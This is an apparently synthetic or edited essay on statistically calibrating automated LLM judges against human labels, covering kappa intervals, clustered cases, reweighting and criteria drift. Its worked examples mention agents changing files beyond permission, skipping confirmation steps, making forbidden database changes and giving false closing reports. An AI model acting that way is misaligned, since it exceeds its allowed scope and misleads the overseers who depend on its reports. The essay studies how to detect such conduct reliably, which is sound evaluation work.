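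Resampling also cannot produce an error that the sample does not contain, so if a judge matches every reference label, every resample has perfect agreement too. *Evaluation of Jackknife and Bootstrap for Defining Confidence Intervals* found that, for a different agreement coefficient, both formula and bootstrap intervals missed the true value more often as that value approached 1. Near 1, many samples contain no disagreement. Arawjo writes that 100% agreement on 30 cases "raises more questions than it answers", and suggests adding two made-up cases, one false positive and one false negative, before correcting a judge's scores. This is crude, but it stops the calculation from treating the judge as perfect.

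### Rare labels and total size

The number of cases in a calibration set can be a misleading guide to its value. Suppose a judge catches all 20 violations in a set. A judge that misses a share m of violations would catch all 20 with probability (1 − m)²⁰, and this falls to 5% when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.14

So the judge could still miss about 14% of violations, whether the set also contains 30 clean transcripts or 3,000. To bring this upper limit below 5%, the judge would have to catch 59 out of 59 violations, and to bring it below 1%, 299 out of 299. In Jarmak's example, only 20 of every 1,000 items are defects, so a random sample would need nearly 3,000 items to include 59 defects.

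Judge A did miss some violations. The Wilson interval for its sensitivity, 14 out of 20, is 0.48 to 0.85, and for its specificity, 27 out of 30, it is 0.74 to 0.97. This uncertainty carries over into anything calculated from the two rates. If A flags 13% of a very large new batch, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a prevalence of 5%. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, leaving out the negligible error in the 13%, is

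variance = [(1 − π)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / clean cases + π² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / violations] / J²

where π is the corrected prevalence. With A's calibration counts:

[0.95² × 0.09/30 + 0.05² × 0.21/20] / 0.60² = 0.0076

The standard error is 0.087, so the estimate is 5% plus or minus 17 percentage points. The model could break the rule almost never or in as many as a fifth of its transcripts.

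About 99% of the variance comes from specificity, so the calibration set needs more clean transcripts. Increasing them from 30 to about 390, with the same 20 violations, would reduce the error to 5 points. The number of clean transcripts limits how precisely a team can estimate a low violation rate. More violations would help it estimate how often the evaluator misses them.

### A small protocol in practice

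The calibration in *Fig* is on a scale many teams can manage. One reviewer labelled 59 cases from 37 games, deciding in each whether an AI player had attempted a particular behaviour. A second reviewer independently labelled a random 20 of them. The interface hid the judges' verdicts from both reviewers.

The reviewers agreed on 17 of the 20 cases (85%), with a Wilson interval from 64% to 95%. If the labels in the subset were evenly divided, as they nearly were in the full set, κ would be 0.70 and the simple formula would give an interval from 0.39 to 1.01, even though κ cannot exceed 1. This much agreement is enough to rule out two people labelling at random, but 20 cases are too few to show whether people apply the criteria almost identically or differ in a third of cases. The reference labels for the other 39 cases reflect only one person's judgment.

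There were 57 usable reference labels, 28 positive and 29 negative. The generic judge left one of these cases unanswered, and the bespoke judge, which used the tailored rubric, left eight. Which judge looks better depends on how the researchers treat those cases:

| Treatment of unanswered cases | Generic judge | Bespoke judge |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 49/57 (86.0%) | 44/57 (77.2%) |
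| Leave out each judge's own | 49/56 (87.5%) | 44/49 (89.8%) |
| Compare only cases that both answered | 43/49 (87.8%) | 44/49 (89.8%) |
| Pass them to a person who labels them correctly | 50/57 (87.7%) | 52/57 (91.2%) |

The generic judge's lead in the first row comes entirely from the eight cases that the bespoke judge left unanswered. The generic judge got six of those right, got one wrong and failed on the other. On the remaining 49 cases, it got one fewer right than the bespoke judge.

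The first row is the right one if the judge will run unattended and unanswered cases are lost. If a person handles whatever the judge cannot, the last row is closer to right, though the bespoke judge would then send that person eight cases and the generic judge one. Leaving cases out is the riskiest choice, since a judge can raise its score by declining the hard ones. Comparing only the shared cases at least tests both judges on the same material. It is also a reasonable way to estimate what the bespoke judge could do once repaired, and *Fig* attributes that judge's extra failures mainly to faulty implementation.

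None of these differences is large enough to show which judge is better. Under the first rule, the split most favourable to the generic judge is six cases that only the generic judge got right and one that only the bespoke judge got right. Equally good judges would produce a split at least that uneven 12.5% of the time. The *Fig* team kept the generic judge because it was cheaper and the bespoke one was not significantly better. That choice is reasonable on cost, but 57 cases do not show that the two judges are equally accurate.

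The same paper shows how little κ can establish with about two dozen cases. Two reviewers judged whether the opponents in the games behaved realistically, first with scripted opponents and then with partly model-driven ones. Raw agreement rose from 13 of 23 to 18 of 25, while κ fell from 0.11 to −0.13. The simple formula gives intervals of −0.30 to 0.52 and −0.84 to 0.58, which are too wide to tell whether the reviewers became more or less consistent, or whether they agreed beyond chance at all.

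### Stratified samples and reweighting

Jarmak's stratified set has 40 cases from each of three groups, although a stream of 1,000 items contains 950 routine passes, 30 borderline cases and 20 defects. A judge flags 32 of the 40 defects and 12 of the other 80 items. Suppose 2 of those 12 false alarms were routine passes and 10 were borderline. Reweighting applies the flag rate in each group to that group's real size:

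| Group | In the stream | In the set | Flagged in the set | Expected flags in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine passes | 950 | 40 | 2 | 47.5 |
| Borderline cases | 30 | 40 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Defects | 20 | 40 | 32 | 16 |

The expected flags then give a very different account of the same judge:

| | In the set | In the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.94 |
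| Raw agreement | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| κ | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Share of flags that are right | 73% | 23% |

Jarmak notes that a balanced set can estimate the error rates within each class without reweighting. That works for sensitivity here, because all the defects form one group. But any estimate that combines groups sampled at different rates needs reweighting. Specificity is one, because borderline cases are half of the non-defects in the set but only about 3% of those in the stream.

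Stratifying gives a much better estimate of sensitivity but makes the overall figure less certain. Each routine pass in the set represents almost 24 items in the stream. If the judge had flagged three routine passes instead of two, the expected number of flags would have risen from 71 to about 95, and κ would have fallen from 0.33 to 0.25. A team that cares about the total number of false alarms therefore needs to label more than 40 routine passes.

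*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, used a small set of human labels to choose between two automated judges. DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 both judged 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. Without seeing either verdict, one of the researchers labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the 2,748 agreements. Each labelled agreement therefore counted about 11 times as much as a labelled disagreement. After weighting, DeepSeek agreed with the researcher on 91.4% of responses and Claude on 90.0%.

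Without the weights, DeepSeek would have scored only about 76%, because the judges disagreed on half of the labelled responses and at least one judge must be wrong in each disagreement. The researcher labelled every disagreement, which suits the study's purpose because only disagreements can show which judge is closer to the researcher's labels. The researcher agreed with DeepSeek on about three in five of them, a margin too wide to attribute to chance if the responses were independent. The weighted figures also imply that both judges were wrong on roughly 6% of the responses on which they agreed, and a check limited to disagreements would have missed these errors.

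### Cases that are not independent

All the intervals so far assume that each case adds new information. That assumption fails when several cases come from the same task. Im's 2,160 customer-service episodes came from 90 tasks, each run 24 times. A task feature that misleads the judge can do so in all 24 runs.

The judge agreed with the benchmark's scoring on 56.2% of episodes. Treating the episodes as independent would give a 95% interval from 54.1% to 58.3%. Im instead resampled whole tasks and got an interval from 49.6% to 62.7%, about three times as wide. A sample of only about 220 independent episodes would give an interval of that width.

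Statisticians summarise this loss with the design effect:

effective number of cases = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of cases per task and ρ is the correlation between results on the same task. Im's interval implies a ρ of about 0.38. With that correlation, the 90 tasks could never provide more information than about 235 independent cases, however many times they were run, so adding new tasks would help far more than repeating the existing ones.

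The same approach works for κ. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* describes a clustered bootstrap that draws clusters at random, keeps all the cases in each, and calculates κ on the result. A cluster might be a task, a conversation or a document. The bootstrap still needs a fair number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard adjustment for clustered questions also gave inaccurate intervals when there was little data.

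Repeated labels can also inflate the apparent number of cases, though less obviously. *Fig* reports a second calibration in which two people rated 30 newly generated scenarios. The generic judge agreed with 48 of the 54 ratings left after unclear ones were removed. Those 54 ratings cover at most 30 scenarios, and most of the judge's verdicts are counted twice, once against each reviewer. The comparison of opponents has a similar weakness, because the 30 episodes with partly model-driven opponents came from only six games.

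Running the judge again on the same transcripts adds even less information. If a team ran judge A three times on its 50 transcripts and entered all 150 comparisons into the formula, the interval for κ would shrink from 0.39–0.84 to 0.48–0.75. The narrower interval would be misleading, because the set would still have only 20 violations and 30 clean transcripts. The repeated runs do show whether the judge gives the same verdict each time.

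### What 20, 50 and 200 cases can decide

The table below assumes independent cases that nobody used to revise the criteria. The second and third columns also assume that both labels are equally common, and count κ as clearly above or below 0.61 based on the Wilson interval. The last two columns give the same one-sided 95% upper limit on the miss rate as before, for a judge that misses nothing.

| Cases | Matches that show κ is above 0.61 | Matches that show κ is below 0.61 | Miss rate still possible if half are violations | Miss rate still possible if 5% are violations |
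|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | All 20 | 12 or fewer | 26% | 95% |
| 50 | 46 or more | 34 or fewer | 11% | 63–78% |
| 200 | 172 or more | 150 or fewer | 3% | 26% |

Twenty cases are enough to find a reversed label, a judge that guesses, or criteria that two people read in opposite ways. They are too few to approve a judge unless it gets all of them right, and they are a poor basis for choosing between alternatives. Arawjo demonstrated this by scoring eight prompts for a small model that sorted support tickets against known answers. Picking the prompt with the highest score on 20 tickets was wrong 43% of the time. Properly calculated intervals ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3% of samples of 20 tickets, compared with 97% of samples of 80. Choosing between judges by their scores against reference labels is the same kind of problem.

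With 50 cases, a team can reject a mediocre judge and approve an excellent one if both labels are common. Judge A, with 41 matches, falls in the wide range between them, where 50 cases are too few to decide. Fifty cases can also show which mistakes a judge makes most often, which may be more useful than its κ. Arawjo's minimum of 15 human labels and target of 30 for each condition are in this size range, but they apply to correcting a judge's average score, not to trusting its individual labels.

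Two hundred cases would narrow the interval for judge A's κ only to between 0.50 and 0.73, which includes values on both sides of the usual pass mark. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 cases can give a corrected rate with an interval shorter than 0.1, but their estimate is for a favourable setting. For judge A and a prevalence of 5%, 200 cases in the original proportions would leave an error of about 9 points either way. If the 200 transcripts come from ten models, with only 20 from each, the first row of the table applies to any claim about the judge's accuracy on a single model.

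## Whether and how the results should change the criteria

A calibration set that is too small to estimate κ well can still expose a badly written rule. In the petunia study, the experts and the judge disagreed about how precisely an answer had to name a vector, and Pencharz and colleagues could have changed either the judge or the rule. Some researchers think teams should rewrite their criteria after such a disagreement, because people find out what they mean by a rule only when they apply it. Others want the criteria fixed before anyone compares labels, because a team can raise agreement by changing the rule until it fits the existing labels.

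### Criteria drift

For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues built a tool that suggests criteria and automatic checks and asks the user to grade some outputs, then watched nine practitioners use it. The participants needed criteria before they could grade, but grading led them to add rules for faults they had not expected and to reinterpret existing rules after seeing what the model tended to produce. The researchers called this criteria drift, and it is an argument for revising criteria after grading begins. If it is common, nobody can write a complete rubric before reading some outputs, and a rubric frozen too early holds labellers to a standard that its writers no longer accept.

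Jarmak recommends that experts label the same sample independently, study their disagreements, revise the definitions and repeat the process on fresh items. In Jarmak's example, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, six annotators continued until their κ reached 0.88 and only then tested an automated annotator.

Nine practitioners are a small sample, and the fact that people revise their criteria does not show that the new criteria are better. Reinterpreting a rule to suit a model's habits is also what supporters of frozen criteria worry about. For example, after reading 30 transcripts in which an agent skips a confirmation step, a labeller may decide that the step never mattered.

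In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) had different people write and apply the criteria. Their benchmark scores chatbots' replies to people seeking mental-health support for behaviour that might encourage users to rely on the chatbot instead of their own judgement. Three clinical experts wrote and finalised the 20 attributes before seven other reviewers applied them, so the reviewers could not adjust an attribute to make it easier to agree on.

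Repeating rounds until agreement reaches a target can also overstate agreement, even if every round uses new cases. Suppose two people truly agree on 75% of cases and use both labels equally often, for a κ of 0.50. They label 20 new cases per round and stop once they match on at least 17, for a κ of about 0.70. Even if none of their revisions helps, they have a 22.5% chance of reaching that target by luck in any one round, and a 72% chance of reaching it within five rounds. To estimate their true agreement, they need to label another set of new cases after they stop.

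### Sorting disagreements by cause

Whether a disagreement should change the criteria depends on its cause. In the invented run of 50 transcripts, at least one judge disagreed with the reference on 12. Suppose the rule forbids the agent from changing files outside its assigned folder without permission, and a person rereads all 12 transcripts. The causes below are also invented.

| Cause | Transcripts | What the person finds | Action |
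|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference label | 2 labelled clean that both judges flagged | The labellers overlooked a command that changed a file | Correct the label |
| Ambiguous criterion | 3 labelled violations that both judges cleared | The agent changed a file and then restored it, which the rule does not cover | Rewrite the rule and relabel |
| Missing information | 2 labelled violations that both judges cleared | The judges' prompt left out the part of the log with the change | Supply the full log and rerun the judges |
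| Evaluator's systematic error | 4 on which only one judge was wrong | B twice accepted the agent's false closing report and once treated reading a file as changing it; A missed a change made by a script | Fix or replace the judge, or send such cases to a person |
| No single answer | 1 labelled clean that both judges flagged | The user said "do whatever it takes", which may or may not be permission | Record both answers and set a policy |

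Only the ambiguous criterion clearly needs a new rule. The last case may need one if the team wants a fixed policy on vague permission, but the team could instead keep both answers, as in the response sets described earlier.

The labels people gave before adjudication help to separate these causes. If both people independently chose the same label and the judge chose another, the rule is probably clear enough and the judge is more likely to be wrong. If the people also disagreed with each other, the problem may lie in the rule or the case itself. The person rereading the transcripts should not know which label came from the judge.

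**Wrong labels.** Rechecking only the transcripts on which a judge disagrees with the reference favours that judge. With yes-or-no labels, every correction turns a disagreement into a match, so the judge's raw agreement can't fall. Correcting the two labels in the table raises A's matches from 41 to 43. If the reference labels were also wrong for two of the original 41 matches, correcting those too would bring A back to 41.

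It is better to check the whole set for the same mistake. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) had experts label 1,000 pairs of Chinese government directives by how the later one affected the earlier one. An audit then looked for pairs whose directives came from different jurisdictions, because one prefecture cannot revise another's policy. It covered every pair, whether or not a model had disagreed with the label. People adjudicated the 158 pairs it found and changed 60 labels to "unrelated".

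**Ambiguous criteria.** Low agreement between people does not by itself prove that a rule is ambiguous. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with three people who scored recordings of customer-support calls on eight criteria. The people's rankings barely correlated on two of them, overall fidelity (0.11) and how well the agent adapted its speaking rate (0.17). Sayyad and colleagues blame the rubric and sensibly propose to drop both criteria from headline results, rewrite them and repeat the validation.

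But the correlation was even lower for speech clarity (0.01), which had almost the same average score as overall fidelity, and the researchers did not single it out for rewriting. People also scored overall fidelity from 1 to 5, while the judge scored it from 0 to 2 and the researchers stretched its scores to fit. Some of the disagreement between the judge and the people would therefore remain however clearly the definitions were rewritten. Reviewing a few disputed recordings would be a better guide to the cause than any of these statistics.

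A team can easily test whether missing information caused a disagreement by supplying the information and seeing whether the label changes. Im found a fault that cut tool results short in the packets prepared for the human labellers, and fixed it before they started. The automated judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had also worked from shortened text. Of the 120 episodes that people labelled, 57 had transcripts longer than its limit. When Im reran the judge on the full text, its verdict changed on only eight episodes, and its agreement with people rose by at most two percentage points on any question. The missing text therefore explained little of the judge's leniency.

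Changing the rule to accommodate an evaluator's systematic error would hide the error. Sayyad and colleagues deliberately clipped eight recordings, cutting off the peaks of the sound wave. The human raters' average score for audio clarity fell by at least a point on all eight, while the automated judge's fell that much on none. The judge lowered its score for natural-sounding speech on four of the eight, so it did react to the distortion, though not in its clarity score. Sayyad and colleagues suggest using a simple signal-processing check to find clipped calls and send them to a person. This would catch clipping that the judge misses without changing the definition of clarity.

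### How a revised rule can raise kappa

The way the team settles an ambiguous rule can change an evaluator's agreement with the reference labels. For the three transcripts with restored files, the team could count a change as a violation even if the agent undoes it, or consider only the final state of the files. If only the final state counts, the three transcripts are labeled clean, and A, which had cleared them, gains three matches.

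The new rule also applies to transcripts that nobody disputed. Suppose the agent had restored the files in two of the 12 violations that both judges flagged. Under the new rule those two are also clean, so A's flags on them become false alarms.

| Reference labels | A's matches | A's κ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 of 50 | 0.615 |
| Two wrong labels corrected | 43 of 50 | 0.71 |
| New rule applied only to the three disputed transcripts | 46 of 50 | 0.83 |
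| New rule applied to all transcripts | 44 of 50 | 0.73 |

Judge A gave the same 50 labels throughout. A team that relabelled only the disputed transcripts would report "almost perfect" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale, mostly because it had applied its new rule selectively. Even the 0.73 comes from transcripts the team read while choosing the rule. The team would need new transcripts to estimate how well Judge A agrees with people under that rule.

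The table does not help a team choose between the two versions of the rule. A team can reasonably ignore a change that the agent reversed if it wants to know whether the files are intact, but it should count the change if it wants to know whether agents respect their limits, even though A's κ would then stay at 0.71.

### Relabelling policy compliance in tau2-bench

Im's two labellers faced a similar choice. They judged whether a customer-service agent had followed the company's written policy, and in the first round they agreed on only 65% of the 120 episodes. They then held one meeting about the criteria, following a procedure they had declared in advance. They decided that an episode complied if its final state did, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. Each then independently relabelled all 120 episodes by this criterion.

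| | First round | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.650 | 0.742 |
| κ | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.315 | 0.595 |

Depending on the statistic, the meeting helped a little, made no difference or nearly doubled agreement. Solving the formula for κ gives the expected agreement in each round:

expected agreement = (raw agreement − κ) / (1 − κ)

First round: (0.650 − 0.317) / (1 − 0.317) = 0.49

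After the meeting: (0.742 − 0.306) / (1 − 0.306) = 0.63

Raw agreement rose by 9 percentage points, but expected agreement rose by 14 because both people now said "compliant" more often. AC1 rose because its own estimate of chance agreement fell from 0.49 to 0.36.

The three statistics also determine most of the counts. In the first round, the two people agreed on 78 episodes and disagreed on 42. They agreed on one label for 48 episodes and on the other for 30, but the statistics don't determine which label had the 48. After the meeting, both people called 76 episodes compliant and 13 non-compliant, and they disagreed on 31. The number of episodes that both called non-compliant therefore fell from at least 30 to 13, and agreement on that label fell from at least 0.59 to 0.46, so all of the improvement was in agreement about compliant episodes.

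This does not prove that the meeting failed, because the more lenient rule made violations rarer, which by itself tends to lower κ. The gain in raw agreement is also weak evidence that the new rule is clearer. The labellers had already read every episode, and no comparison group relabelled the episodes without a meeting. The question had also changed from whether the agent followed the policy to whether the outcome complied with it, so the two rounds did not measure quite the same thing.

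Im's procedure avoids the worst form of manufactured agreement, which is to keep relabelling until agreement reaches a target. The two people met and relabelled only once. Im also kept the original labels and published the disappointing κ next to the better-looking figures.

The labellers' remaining disagreements had a large effect on the reference. Of its 37 non-compliant episodes, the labellers had independently agreed on only 13. The other 24 came from the adjudication meeting, so about two thirds of the violations Im tested the judges against were episodes that one labeller had first called compliant.

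### Giving a stronger judge the policy

If a judge overlooks policy violations, an obvious remedy is to give it the policy. Im tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 120 episodes, using full transcripts both times. The first three rows are weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on task correctness | 73.7% | 58.0% |
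| Task wrongly passed | 13.1% | 0% |
| Task wrongly failed | 13.2% | 42.0% |
| Forbidden database changes passed | 6 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Fully correct episodes failed | 11 of 55 | 40 of 55 |

The policy eliminated false passes and more than tripled false fails. People judged 43.2% of all episodes to be failures, which implies that the judge's sensitivity rose from about 0.70 to 1 and its specificity fell from 0.77 to 0.26. Youden's J fell from 0.46 to 0.26. A team that only looked at the forbidden changes would think it had fixed the judge. Raw agreement alone wouldn't show that the judge now caught every bad episode.

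The judge's agreement with people fell even on policy compliance, from 59.9% to 46.0%. This is possibly because it had the company's policy but not the labellers' rule about corrected mistakes, so it may have failed episodes that people forgave. Im's experiment can't separate this explanation from a general increase in strictness. Adding the labellers' rule to the prompt and running the judge again would be an easy way to find out.

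The same document barely changed the weaker judges' agreement on task correctness, which went from 60.4% to 61.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 61.7% to 61.5% for GPT-4.1. A change that is harmless with one judge can therefore sharply reduce another's agreement, so a team that gives its judge more information has to recalibrate it, even if the information is correct and relevant.

### When the criteria change but the reference does not

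Chang and colleagues changed their criteria after collecting most of their labels. At first, they told the expert annotators to mark two directives as unrelated only if the subjects were clearly different. Under the stricter final codebook, two directives were related only if they concerned the same programme, regime or initiative. Gas regulations from two different cities would therefore be unrelated, however similar their wording.

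Two coders who labelled 119 pairs under the final codebook reached a κ of 0.53 across the five labels. They agreed on whether the directives were related at all for 88% of pairs, but each agreed with the original reference on this for only about 44%.

Chang and colleagues then wrote a training guide and tried it on two new coders. The coders studied 90 pairs that came with earlier labels and written explanations, and took a blind test on 30 others.

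| Comparison on the blind test | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| First coder with second coder | 66.7% | 0.52 |
| First coder with original reference | 16.7% | 0.04 |
| Second coder with original reference | 13.3% | 0.01 |

These figures are more likely to mean that the original reference follows an older rule than that both new coders learned the same mistake, since other evidence supports the new coders. The test also exaggerates the gap, because the old and new rules were known to conflict on 16 of the 30 pairs, and the original reference marked all 30 as related.

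The new coders' agreement is encouraging because people who had no part in writing the codebook applied it about as consistently as the earlier pair did, even though their set was harder. Agreement was measured after the training, however, so the results don't show how much the training contributed. They also can't show that the strict rule is the right one, which depends on what the researchers want "related" to mean.

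Leaving old labels in place can distort conclusions about models. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on the original labels. Its κ of 0.524 against those labels nearly equalled the 0.527 between the two earlier coders, and they say that the model reached the human ceiling. But the original labels were made under the lenient rule, while the two coders' agreement was measured under the strict one. Those coders would have scored far lower against the original labels.

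One coder also relabelled 117 pairs under the strict rule, most of them near the disputed boundary. Against these labels, the trained model's κ was 0.11 and GPT-5's was 0.26, although the trained model had been well ahead on the original benchmark. This reversal shows that a judge tuned to the old criteria can lose its advantage when the criteria change, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that one coder's labels on unusually hard pairs are not enough to rank the models.

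### Training the people instead

Teams that want to keep their criteria fixed can try to improve agreement by training the labellers. In the mental-health study by Badawi and colleagues, the seven reviewers labelled one set of cases, attended a workshop about their disagreements and labelled another set. The three experts who had written the criteria supplied the reference labels.

| Reviewer | Agreement with experts before | After | Change in points |
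|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

Badawi and colleagues removed the seventh reviewer and conclude that the training worked for the other six. That is plausible, since the two reviewers who gained most had started among the lowest. But people who score unusually low in one round tend to score higher in the next by chance alone. Each reviewer assigned up to 400 labels per round, but these came from only five user messages and the 25 replies to them. If the second five messages were easier, part of the gain would have come from the messages rather than the workshop.

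After training, the panel's average agreement with the experts is 78.8% without the seventh reviewer and 77.4% with that reviewer included. The difference is small, but the researchers used the second round both to choose the panel and to report its agreement. A third set of messages would have given a fairer figure for the six who remained.

Training of this kind also assumes the experts are right. It teaches reviewers to apply the criteria as the experts do, which can correct careless reading but can also spread an expert's mistake to the whole panel. If several reviewers keep making the same objection after the workshop, the experts should probably reconsider the rule.

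### Revising on some cases and testing on others

The two sides disagree less about what to do than it first appears. Criteria drift is a reason to let people revise after reading real outputs, and the risk of manufactured agreement is a reason not to measure success on the outputs that prompted the revision. A team can respect both by dividing its cases:

1. Before anyone reads the cases, set some aside as held-out cases. Cases from the same task or conversation must stay on the same side of the split, because Jarmak points out that a random split can otherwise put near-copies of a case on both sides.
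2. Have two people label the remaining cases independently. Run the judge, sort the disagreements by cause, and revise the criteria or the judge as often as necessary.
3. Freeze the criteria, the judge and its prompt, and write down the pass mark.
4. Have two people label the held-out cases under the frozen criteria without seeing the judge's labels. If these cases already have labels from an older version, relabel all of them.
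5. Run the judge on the held-out cases once, and report the result even if it is disappointing.

The held-out cases may reveal another ambiguity in the criteria, and often will if Shankar and colleagues are right about criteria drift. The team should still report the result under the frozen version and save any change for the next version. If the team uses those cases to revise a rule, it should run the next test on new cases.

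This makes revising the criteria difficult for teams with few labels. Splitting 50 cases in half leaves 25 for the test, and if the judge matches the reference on 22 of them, the Wilson interval for its raw agreement runs from 70% to 96%. It may be better to use 15 or 20 cases to find faults in the criteria and keep the rest for the test, since common ambiguities usually show up quickly and rare ones will be missed either way.

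### Versions and repeat calibrations

Besides storing the version of the criteria with each label, Jarmak recommends keeping versions of the tasks that companies use to test coding agents. Any change to a task or its check creates a new version, because rewriting a task while keeping its old scores can make it look as if agents improved when they didn't. When the set changes, Jarmak suggests running the old and new versions side by side for a while and comparing results on the cases they share. The same practice suits a calibration set.

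How much of the calibration a team has to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| New judge, judge version or prompt | None, if nobody used the held-out labels to choose or adjust it |
| New criteria | New labels for every case the change could affect, including undisputed ones |
| New models to be judged | Labels for outputs from those models |

A new judge is the easiest change to test, and Sayyad and colleagues show why it needs testing. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with two newer Gemini models and left the prompts, recordings and human scores unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the recordings about as well as its predecessor, but it scored audio clarity 1.5 points below the average human score on a five-point scale. The share of recordings on which the judge's clarity score came within a point of that average fell from 89% to 35%. Gemini 3.5 Flash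 didn't have this problem, and came within a point on at least 60% of recordings for all eight criteria. A team that checked only the correlation would have accepted both models, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro far more calls would have failed any fixed pass mark for clarity.

New models to be judged are harder to deal with because the judge's error rates may not carry over to them, as Fiedler found. They may also behave in ways that nobody anticipated when writing the criteria, which is another case of criteria drift. A small labelled sample from each new model can at least show whether the criteria still cover its behaviour.

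The report on each calibration should let readers tell an improvement in the judge from a change in the rules. For that, they need:

- the version of the criteria, what changed since the last version, and which cases prompted the change
- the judge's model, version, settings and prompt, and what information it received
- how many rounds of revision took place and how the team decided to stop
- whether the labellers had seen the cases before, and how well they agreed before adjudication
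- the full table of counts on the held-out cases, with any excluded cases and the reasons for leaving them out
- results under both the old and new criteria on the same cases, if the criteria have changed

The last item matters even to readers who don't care about κ. In the invented run, the corrected reference contains 22 violations in 50 transcripts. When restored files no longer count as violations, the number falls to 17 and the rate from 44% to 34%, although the agents' behaviour is the same. Without both figures, someone comparing this year's rate with last year's could easily mistake the rule change for safer behaviour.
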